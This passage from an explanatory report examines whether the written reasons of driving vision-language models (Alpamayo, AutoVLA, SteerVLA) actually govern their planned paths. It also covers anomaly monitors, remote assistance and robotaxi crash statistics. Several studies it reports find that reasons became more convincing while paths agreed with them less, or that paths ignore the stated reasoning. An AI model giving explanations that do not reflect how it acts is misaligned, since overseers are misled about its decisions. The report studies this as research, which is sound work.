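Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded values). The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded values. On the road, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in five steps. If the acceleration starts at 1 metre per second squared and the right value is −2, each step subtracts 0.6. Different noise can lead to different paths, so the decoder can produce one path that passes an obstacle and another that waits behind it.

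The decoder receives the language model's internal representation of the images, the car's motion and the reason, so it can plan a path without using the reason.

### The Chain of Causation

Recordings of driving don't include the driver's reasons, so NVIDIA had to add them. It found that explanations in earlier datasets were often vague ("be cautious"), included irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or mentioned events that happened later in the clip. A model trained on explanations that mention later events learns to cite things it cannot yet detect.

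To make its Chain of Causation labels, NVIDIA splits each driving clip at the moment of decision, usually half a second before the driver changes speed or direction. The annotator first watches the two seconds before that moment and lists what might matter, such as a stopped truck. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list of 15 types, and writes a sentence linking it to causes already noted. This keeps annotators from explaining a decision by something that happened after it. NVIDIA collected 700,000 labelled clips, most of which it labelled automatically with models such as GPT-5.

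The labels are still guesses about why someone drove a certain way, since nobody asked the drivers. The labels are also not formal causal models.

NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate these labels and the recorded paths. After this training, the model sometimes named causes that were not in the scene, and its paths sometimes contradicted its text. At one stop sign, the text described stopping and then driving on, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed.

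Reinforcement learning was meant to correct both faults. The model produces several pairs of reason and path for each scene, and training makes the better pairs more likely. A large language model scores each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A simple program checks whether the path matches what the reason describes. Other rewards favour paths that stay close to the human driver's and avoid collisions and jerky movement.

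| Training | Grade of reasons | Reason and path agree | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reward for agreement as well | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for good reasons, its explanations became more convincing, but its path became less likely to match them. Anyone who judged the model by its explanations would have overestimated its improvement. The later rise in agreement between explanation and path is real but unsurprising, because NVIDIA measured it with the same kind of check it had used to reward the model.

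### Whether explanations improve driving

To isolate the effect of explanations, NVIDIA trained three versions of a small model on the same clips. The first learned only paths, the second also learned short labels for manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate", and the third learned the Chain of Causation. Each version proposed six paths for every difficult scene. On average, the closest path was 0.994 metres from the human driver's for the first version, 0.928 for the second and 0.868 for the third.

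Explanations reduced the error by about 12%, but half of that reduction came from naming the manoeuvre. In more ordinary scenes, the reduction was about 5%.

NVIDIA also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. It left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the path-only version (35% fewer), and had close encounters in 3%, compared with 4% (25% fewer). The difference in road departures amounts to four or five scenes, and the difference in close encounters to less than one, which is well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA left out encounters in which another vehicle came up from behind, the two versions drove almost the same distance between incidents, 0.87 and 0.86 km. The other road users followed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

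The model needs 99 milliseconds to make each plan, and it spends 70 of them producing the reason. A car at 65 mph travels 2.9 metres while the model plans, compared with 0.8 metres for the path-only version. The model is still fast enough for real driving, and NVIDIA's test car drove through city traffic without human intervention.

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. The first produces a reasoning trace and then a detailed instruction, such as to slow down sharply and move slightly right before a stop sign. The second receives the camera image and the instruction, but not the trace, and plans the path. Because the first model only produces text, it should keep more of the knowledge from its original training.

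SteerVLA scored 90.71 across 220 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, 4.77 points more than SimLingo, the best earlier system. The score combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for infractions. Splitting the work between two models accounted for 2.87 points of that lead, and more detailed instructions and reasoning traces accounted for the rest.

On a subset of rare scenarios, including roadworks, accidents and blocked junctions, the lead grew to 8.04 points. This would be expected if general knowledge helps most where driving experience is limited. But SteerVLA also learned to drive in CARLA, so its training may have included similar scenes. It took 2.51 seconds to make each decision, with the simulation paused, and a real car at 65 mph would travel 73 metres in that time.

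Both results support the claim that training on explanations improves driving, at least modestly. Tang and colleagues suggest that explanations may be most useful during training, after which a model could drive without producing them.

Training a language model to drive can also damage the knowledge it was chosen for. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with general-purpose models built on the same or closely related language models. On their causal questions about road scenes, Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, scored 36.9%, about 34 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason 2. OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only 2.3 percentage points below its parent model.

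Alpamayo scored worse than random guessing, which a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain. Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, so trouble with the answer format may account for part of the low score.

### Changing the reason and measuring the path

Replacing only the reason is the direct way to test whether it controls the path. Chembu and colleagues did this for one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. They gave each model five substitute reasons: a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, the light has turned red, the car should speed up, it should turn left, or it should turn right. They then repeated the test with the camera images, the motion history or both hidden.

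Alpamayo 1.5's paths looked the same for all five reasons, even with the camera images and motion history hidden. OpenREAD's paths did not change with the reason while it had camera images. They differed somewhat without the images, and more when the motion history was also missing. Both models apparently planned from sensor data rather than from the text. But the test covered only one scene, and Chembu and colleagues judged the paths by eye.

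The larger test came in October, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons four models gave in hundreds of scenes and ran each test three times. Some edits deleted the reason, and others changed the decision in it, for instance from nudging right to nudging left. Because any change of wording might slightly affect a model, they also measured the effect of paraphrasing each reason and subtracted it.

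The table shows how far each edit moved the path on average, in metres. The last row shows the effect of blanking the cameras, for comparison.

| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Insert another scene's decision | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
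| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For Alpamayo 1.5, however, deleting the reason made no difference, while reversing its meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling, though that depends on what the shift is compared with. It is small for a change as extreme as blanking the cameras. But an average shift of 0.64 metres, growing to about 2.1 metres at the end of the path, could put a car on the wrong side of a row of cones.

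For Alpamayo 1.5, this contradicts the green-light scene's result. The October study deserves more weight because it covered 349 scenes for this model and measured the paths. The green light may also have been visual evidence too strong for any text to outweigh.

A third experiment helps reconcile the first two. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports that hiding Alpamayo 1.5's reasons from its path decoder barely changed its average driving score (4.69 out of 10 with the reasons and 4.81 without). Randomizing the text until it became nonsense made the paths only moderately worse. Alpamayo 1.5 evidently does not need its reasons to plan a path, but a coherent wrong reason can still push the path off course.

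### Agreement without control

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited paths went the way their text described. AutoVLA moved to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both close to the rate expected by chance.

AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its stated reason, even though changing the reason's meaning had little effect on the path. Both come from the same images, so a model that detects a truck on the left can produce the text "nudge right" and a path to the right without one influencing the other. Agreement between text and path is therefore weak evidence that the text determines the path.

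The poor result for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to how it was measured. Manalu and colleagues checked which side the car was on at the end of the path. But NVIDIA's list of decisions includes brief nudges after which the car returns to its original position, so a completed nudge could end on either side.

### What further training repairs

According to Manalu and colleagues, the public version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, and Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning to the same design. Inserting a decision from another scene moved the path about seven times as far in Alpamayo 1.5 as in Alpamayo-R1, and negating the decision moved it about six times as far. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened the stated reason's influence on the path, although the newer model's path matched its stated direction no more often than the older model's did.

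Foutter and colleagues found similarly mixed results in July. An annotator compared the reasons that Alpamayo models produced for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

Their remedy was Pinocchio, a model that checks each link between the camera image and the path:

- whether the description of the scene matches the image;
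- whether the description supports the stated justification;
- whether the justification supports the chosen manoeuvre;
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre;
- whether the path also fits the justification.

The researchers trained Pinocchio on judgements by Google's Gemini, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. They then rewarded a driving model both for passing the checks and for planning accurate paths. The training drives were in America and the main test drives were in Germany.

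All five links held in 61.4% of the German scenes, compared with 57.5% when a language model graded the reasons against an expert's and 43.4% when the reward covered only path error. The 61.4% result came with a path error about 4% higher than under the path-only reward.

To test unfamiliar hazards, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded suitably in 31.8% of them, about twice as often as Alpamayo 1.5's (15.4%). But its stated reason and path responded together, and for the same cause, in only 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is five scenes instead of three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The edited images were unlike anything in the models' training, which may have lowered all the scores.

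Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks and still choose its path by some process other than the reasoning it writes out. Replacing the written reasons of the Pinocchio-trained model, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models, would show whether training had made the model's choice of path depend on them.

Repairing agreement may also reduce a model's causal knowledge. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo 1.5 lost so much of it because its training rewarded reasons that matched ordinary driving paths. This remains a hypothesis because they compared three models with different rewards and did not retrain any of them.

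### Whether the explanations are correct

Manalu and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasons depend on what is in the scene. They digitally removed the object that the model had named as its reason, such as a truck in the lane, and ran the model again. The new reasons consistently no longer mentioned the removed object, but the path did not always follow the new reason.

Foutter and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Before reinforcement learning, their model's description of the scene matched the image in only 48% of the German scenes. Training with Pinocchio raised this to 69%, and grading by a language model raised it to 77%. The two studies used different models, and the object-removal test was also easier to pass because its researchers could remove only objects they could find in the images. The test would therefore have left out any reason that cited an imaginary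 pedestrian.

KITScenes LongTail can be used to compare the reasons a driving model gives with the path it plans in scenes from real roads. Researchers in Karlsruhe and elsewhere collected its 1,000 scenes over two years, concentrating on closures, accidents, roadworks, night driving and bad weather. They used a program to extract the steering and speed changes described in each model's text and compared them with the planned path. In 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, the path lacked at least one change that the text described.

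A simple motion model then carried out the actions in the text instead, which improved the driving score of eight of the ten models. When AutoVLA's text and path disagreed and their scores differed, the text scored higher 86% of the time. In these models, the text often contains a better plan than the one the car would carry out.

The two exceptions, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, drove best, averaging 4.69 and 5.06 out of 10. Alpamayo 2 also had a lower path error (2.51 metres compared with 3.30), but it carried out every action in its text in only 14% of scenes. When its text and path disagreed, the text was better only 38% of the time, so forcing the car to follow its explanation would have made it drive worse.

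One reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13 on these scenes, lower than both conventional end-to-end models. Hiding the reasons from Alpamayo 2 changed its score by only 0.04 points, so its lead over the conventional models probably comes from its training rather than from reasoning in words as it drives.

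## Recognising an unfamiliar situation, stopping and asking for help

A driving model that averages about 5 out of 10 on rare scenes could still be safe if it detected which scenes it couldn't handle, because it could then slow down, find a safe place to wait and ask a person for help. Koopman thinks human drivers get through new situations partly by sensing that something is wrong and reducing the risk to give themselves more time. In Koopman's (2026) conference slides on remote assistance, the car first detects the edge case, then makes itself safer, and then calls for help.

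A car that stops and asks for help doesn't need premise 3, because it doesn't have to reason its way through the situation. But it does have to detect that the situation is unfamiliar, possibly without any earlier example of anything like it.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a network classifies roads as dry or wet and then encounters ice. Its two probabilities must add up to 100%, so it may assign 97% to "dry". Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases, and considers the problem far from solved.

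One alternative is to train several networks on the same recordings from different random starting values and measure how much their planned paths differ. Training on many examples of a situation moves all the networks towards the same answer, but without any examples their paths may spread apart. However, networks with the same training can share a mistake. If all of them treat cones as separate obstacles, they may all plan the same path through the gap.

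Engineers can also measure how far a scene is from the training data. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) calculates its anomaly scores from distances between embeddings. Koopman's frozen road should be easy to flag this way because it is far from both the dry and the wet examples. His damp road lies between them and is harder to flag, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many ordinary roads.

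*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes software that stores situations in which a robot went wrong. It raises an alarm when a new situation is close to those, rather than when it is far from familiar ones. The software can't warn of a failure unlike any earlier one.

Conformal prediction chooses the alarm threshold so that the error rate stays within a set limit. Suppose engineers have 99 past paths that led to a collision, each with a danger score, and are willing to miss 10% of such paths. They calculate (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 and set the threshold at the 90th-highest score. If the next dangerous path is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, it has at least a 90% chance of setting off the alarm.

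That condition is called exchangeability, and a truly unfamiliar situation is likely to violate it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead sets its threshold from successful runs, which limits false alarms rather than misses, but its guarantee also depends on exchangeability.

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the method in the CARLA simulator. They gave two general vision-language models a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and asked whether the path was safe. Without calibration, the models flagged 4.6% and 39.1% of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds. With conformal thresholds that gave more weight to similar past scenes, they flagged 89.6% and 88.4%, close to the 90% target, but they also flagged about half of the safe paths.

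The test scenes were new, but they showed the same three kinds of hazard as the calibration scenes: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. The thresholds therefore carried over to new versions of known hazards, but nobody tested them on a different kind of hazard, such as a flood.

A language model can also look for things in a scene that don't belong together. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), a model first describes a scene in four layers and then checks whether the layers are consistent with each other. A smaller model trained on the results found 90.8% of the anomalies and classified 93.8% of all scenes correctly. If half the scenes were normal, its false-alarm rate was about 3%.

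Most driving models that explain themselves in words have no check for unfamiliar situations. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that methods for detecting unfamiliar input while driving exist, but current evaluations of these models don't include them. Some of the models use their slower language reasoning only for certain scenes. This is in effect a guess about which scenes are unfamiliar, and nobody has validated those guesses.

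### Why most alarms would be false

Even with a 3% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false, because unusual scenes are much rarer than that. Waymo's search of its logs found them in about 0.03% of miles. Suppose a car checks one scene per mile with the smaller model. In a million miles, it would meet 300 unusual scenes and flag 272 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 3.2% of the other 999,700 scenes, or about 32,000 times, so only about one alarm in 120 would be real.

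A taxi driving 150 miles a day would have about five false alarms a day and a real one every three and a half weeks. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3,700 for half of the alarms to be real.

How much this matters depends on what the car does after an alarm. If 4,000 cars each sent five needless requests a day, and each request took a minute to answer, the requests would occupy about 14 remote workers around the clock. Five needless stops a day in freeway lanes would be intolerable. A weak alarm justifies a mild response, as when Koopman noticed the oddly leaning dog and slowed down to look again.

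### Familiar objects in new combinations

Koopman's person, pole and stop sign are all common in training data. A detector that scores each object separately would flag nothing unusual, whether the pole was fixed in the ground or held by a road worker. Scoring the whole image may not help much, because the two scenes can differ by only a few pixels at the foot of the pole. Engineers can't list all the familiar combinations either, since there are about 166 million ways to choose three kinds of object from a thousand.

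The same detectors can react to things that hardly matter. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* lists a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon as an anomaly, although a car should treat that person like any other pedestrian.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's action instead of the scene. A vision-language model watches video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the car ought to do. The monitor compares this prediction with how the car moved. On 235 generated clips, it caught 77.3% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 53.6% for a model that judged the video in one step. Its false alarm rate was also higher, at 12.0% compared with 7.2%.

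Detecting wrong actions is a better goal for a monitor than detecting strange scenes, because a strange scene is harmless if the car does the right thing. But the monitor then has to determine the right action, which is what the driving software got wrong. To prevent a mistake, it would also have to check the planned path, because a warning after the car has moved may come too late.

| Monitor | Looks for | Detected | False alarms |
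|---|---|---|---|
| Marques and colleagues, Qwen model | paths that lead to a collision | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Marques and colleagues, Cosmos model | paths that lead to a collision | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | inappropriate actions | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* | odd scenes | 90.8% | about 3% |

### When stopping is dangerous

Once a car has detected trouble, it needs somewhere safe to wait. Under the industry guide AVSC (2023), it should reach a minimal risk condition, but a car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard. Suppose a driver is following a lorry at 65 mph when the lorry swerves aside, revealing a stationary robotaxi 60 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the cars collide at about 57 mph.

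In November 2026 a Waymo stopped on railway tracks at a San Diego station as the crossing gates came down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports, citing station security staff, that two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through the lowered gate. Nobody was hurt. Breaking the gate was probably better than staying on the tracks. The transit operator is still investigating why the car stopped there.

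An autonomous vehicle that stops on an evacuation route endangers other people. If a single lane out of a burning valley carries 1,200 cars an hour, a robotaxi that blocks it for ten minutes while waiting for advice holds up 200 cars.

Moving after a stop can be worse. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres. Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that it did not wait for remote help before moving. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reduce risk, but here it was based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened.

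Companies have planned for some of these cases. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office points out in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that such a plan assumes the vehicle can get off the road without the advice it requested.

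Waymo told the senator about a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, staff had used it only in training. At that speed, a car takes 17 seconds to cover 15 metres while traffic approaches from behind.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if four conditions hold:

1. The car asks for help in time.
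2. The person understands the scene.
3. The person has the time and the means to resolve it.
4. The person does not make a dangerous mistake.

A car that does not recognise a ramp closure sign, as happened in Phoenix, has nothing to trigger a request for help. When a car does request help, the live camera view may not show enough, and the person helping may need to review earlier video to learn whether someone lying in the road tripped or was hit, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile ago. Koopman expects this to take tens of seconds or longer in complex cases. Even then, company policy may forbid the only movement that would help.

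Koopman writes that every incident in the news is, in a real sense, a failure of one of these conditions. That is partly true by definition, because any mistake a car makes alone can count as a failure to ask for help. The list is more useful for finding what went wrong when the car did ask.

The clearest example is the Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent answered "No". The car had sent the question in time and was waiting safely, so the failure lay in the agent's answer. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, one of them shortly before the agent replied, which may have suggested that the signals were off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

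Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was seeing out-of-date images. Neither seems likely, because Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and signals from its US centres are typically delayed by a fraction of a second.

The office's other objection is stronger. All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when the advice conflicts with something it detects, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But the Waymo in Austin asked for help because it was unsure about the signals, so it had little to check the answer against.

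### What companies disclose

Waymo's letter to the senator and its *Advice, not control* (2026) confirm that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In the letter, Waymo treats the ratio of staff to cars as confidential, although it gives both numbers. Two weeks later, the company also declined to give the ratio to San Francisco's supervisors, according to SFCTA. Waymo's fleet has since grown by about half.

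All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo says that its cars resolve most requests for help on their own before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen. It says the average answer arrives in "a matter of seconds" but gives no worst-case time, which matters more in an emergency.

| Company | One-way signal delay | Can staff move the car directly? |
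|---|---|---|
| Aurora | not disclosed | no |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | no |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | no |
| Nuro | 200 ms | no |
| Tesla | not disclosed | yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | only at 2 mph, to clear a fast lane |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | no |

Markey's office finds the range of delays worrying and notes that no federal standard limits them. For most questions, though, the delay is short compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene.

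The companies disclosed even less about mistakes. Motional reported no crash or near miss that its staff had contributed to, and Waymo declined to answer the question. Waymo says it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining, but it does not say how often this happens. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed Waymo's programme in 2025 and found that it followed the AVSC guide. The audit covered training and working practices, and Waymo's account of it includes no error rate.

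### Eight hundred cars and 70 agents

A surge of requests like the one during San Francisco's power cut can overwhelm remote staff, as a simple model with invented demand illustrates. Suppose 800 robotaxis in a blackout all start requesting confirmation within a few minutes. Each drives for three minutes between requests, and 70 agents each need one minute per answer.

With no queue, each car would ask once every four minutes, making 200 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 70. The queue grows until enough cars are waiting that new requests also fall to 70 a minute. Then 70 × 3 = 210 cars are driving and 590 are standing still. Each request takes 800/70 − 3 = 8.4 minutes to answer for as long as the blackout lasts.

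| Agents | Time per answer | Driving between requests | Total wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 10 seconds | about 40 |
| 70 | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 380 |
| 70 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 590 |
| 140 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 380 |
| 70 | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 380 |

The queue forms once answers take longer than about 17 seconds. An operator whose staff usually answer in ten seconds could therefore seem to have plenty of spare capacity and lose it all when the questions become slightly harder. The model also underestimates delays because it assumes that every agent in the company is available to one city, whereas Waymo assigns requests only to agents certified for that type, and because it ignores cars blocked by another robotaxi. Potter mentions a passenger who was stuck behind a cluster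 of Waymos for 50 minutes.

Koopman notes that the more readily cars ask for help, the larger the possible surge in requests. Making cars more cautious helps them ask in time but makes it more likely that nobody is free to answer. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. That limits new demand, but the cars already on the road still need help.

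### Keeping cars away from the hazard

A company can also narrow the operating domain so that its cars never encounter the situation. This doesn't require better software, and it was the only measure that stopped cars from entering closed freeway lanes.

A restriction reduces service, and it may also reduce safety, because many passengers will travel with human drivers instead. In its letter, Waymo claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. If that held for the trips it gives up, a restriction would reduce serious crashes only when the hazard made those trips more than ten times as dangerous as Waymo's average. That comparison probably favours Waymo too much on freeways, since most of those miles were on city streets. It also leaves out harm that doesn't appear in crash figures, such as blocking an ambulance.

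A company can target a restriction only at something it knows about in advance, such as a forecast storm or a planned closure. No map or forecast would have shown the traffic break on Interstate 280, and avoiding every traffic break would mean avoiding every road where one could happen. Waymo's narrower restriction of November 6, which tried to exclude only the closures, failed within three days.

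Because earthquakes come without warning, the equivalent restriction would keep robotaxis out of San Francisco permanently. If the city wants the service, the cars and staff need to be able to respond without advance notice. After the power cut, Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require some proof that companies could handle an earthquake properly.

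## Measuring safety for events too rare to count

The most direct way to show that a fleet can handle a hazard is to record many encounters with it and no failures. When the hazard is rare, a company will usually change the software before it has recorded enough encounters.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing on every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). If p is 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. Driving n miles without a failure therefore gives engineers 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

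*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a car's safety by test-driving it before release.

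Large fleets now cover such distances, but only after release. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It had driven 170.7 million through 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo writes that it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately. Injuries are much easier to study, since a fleet could show that it matched the human rate of reported injuries by driving about 4 million miles without one.

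The calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same car in the same conditions. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that each software update and each change on the roads could invalidate earlier experience. Another contributor notes that the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini had reached conclusions similar to Kalra and Paddock's.

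### Thirty thousand closed lanes

Wrong entries into closed lanes happen more often than deaths, so they are easier to count. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 closures without a wrong entry.

Waymo runs half a million trips a week. If one trip in 1,000 encountered a closed freeway lane, collecting 30,000 encounters would take 60 weeks, and at one in 10,000 it would take more than 11 years. Waymo would have to leave the relevant software unchanged during that time, but it installed new software for closures in June 2026 and was developing another version by November.

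The encounters also have to be independent, and they are not if 20 cars with the same software pass the same cones in one night. At 20 cars per closure, 30,000 encounters amount to only 1,500 separate tests, and a record with no errors shows only that the software misreads fewer than one closure in 500.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Autonomous vehicle crashes of all kinds, counted together, are common enough to compare with those of human drivers. Waymo uses police records to compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. It gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adjusts for injury crashes that people do not report.

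The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules required companies to report even minor scrapes that most drivers would not, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

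A third comparison, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, used insurance claims and included a benchmark of drivers in recent cars with modern safety features.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes or claims compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes; 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
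| Swiss Re, drivers of recent cars | 25.3 million | 86% fewer property-damage claims; 90% fewer injury claims |

The result in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is based on 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

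Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Its result and the IIHS result count different kinds of crash, but the benchmarks probably also matter. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, which includes quieter districts than those where Waymo's cars drive most.

The comparisons have other weaknesses. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it isn't necessarily safer than an attentive driver.

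Crashes of driverless cars are less likely to injure someone, partly because the cars are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes across all US operators involved a car with no passenger. Among crashes serious enough for the comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

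Whether a car is empty affects how severe a crash is, but not how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not its car is occupied, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars account for most of the safety benefit.

Jang also points out that the companies write the crash descriptions, which is a harder problem to answer. A language model that read them identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. The IIHS researchers may have done better as human readers, but they also relied on descriptions written by the companies.

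Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can make such a comparison for the other US fleets. Tesla and Zoox also claim to be safer than human drivers. IIHS wants the federal regulator to make all companies disclose their mileage.

### What a good average can hide

Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a 95% reduction. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

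A serious weakness could fit inside that range. Suppose one kind of situation accounts for one in 10,000 of human drivers' serious crashes, and a driverless car is 100 times as likely as a human to crash seriously there. Its crashes in that situation would equal 100/10,000, or 1%, of the human total. If the car has 95% fewer serious crashes everywhere else, its overall reduction is still 94%.

The average crash rate does limit how many serious crashes rare situations can have caused in total. If Waymo's cars have at most 15% as many serious crashes as human drivers, then all the rare situations they met on those streets cannot have caused more than that. This counts against premise 1 if "too much risk" means more serious injuries than human drivers cause.

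The ceiling applies only to what the comparison covers. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have entered closed lanes, and crash figures do not include delays to ambulances or events that have not happened yet, such as an earthquake. Waymo also combines data from all its software releases, so a fault that lasts two months, like the one that made its cars pass school buses, has little effect on the total.

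Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices, argued in July 2026 that people should judge autonomous vehicles on data from millions of miles rather than isolated incidents, according to Smart Cities Dive. Four months later, California banned Waymo from freeways because of a few incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported the ban and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. The ban is consistent with that finding, because a falling crash rate on city streets gives little information about whether a car will stay out of a closed freeway lane.

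### Estimating what nobody has met yet

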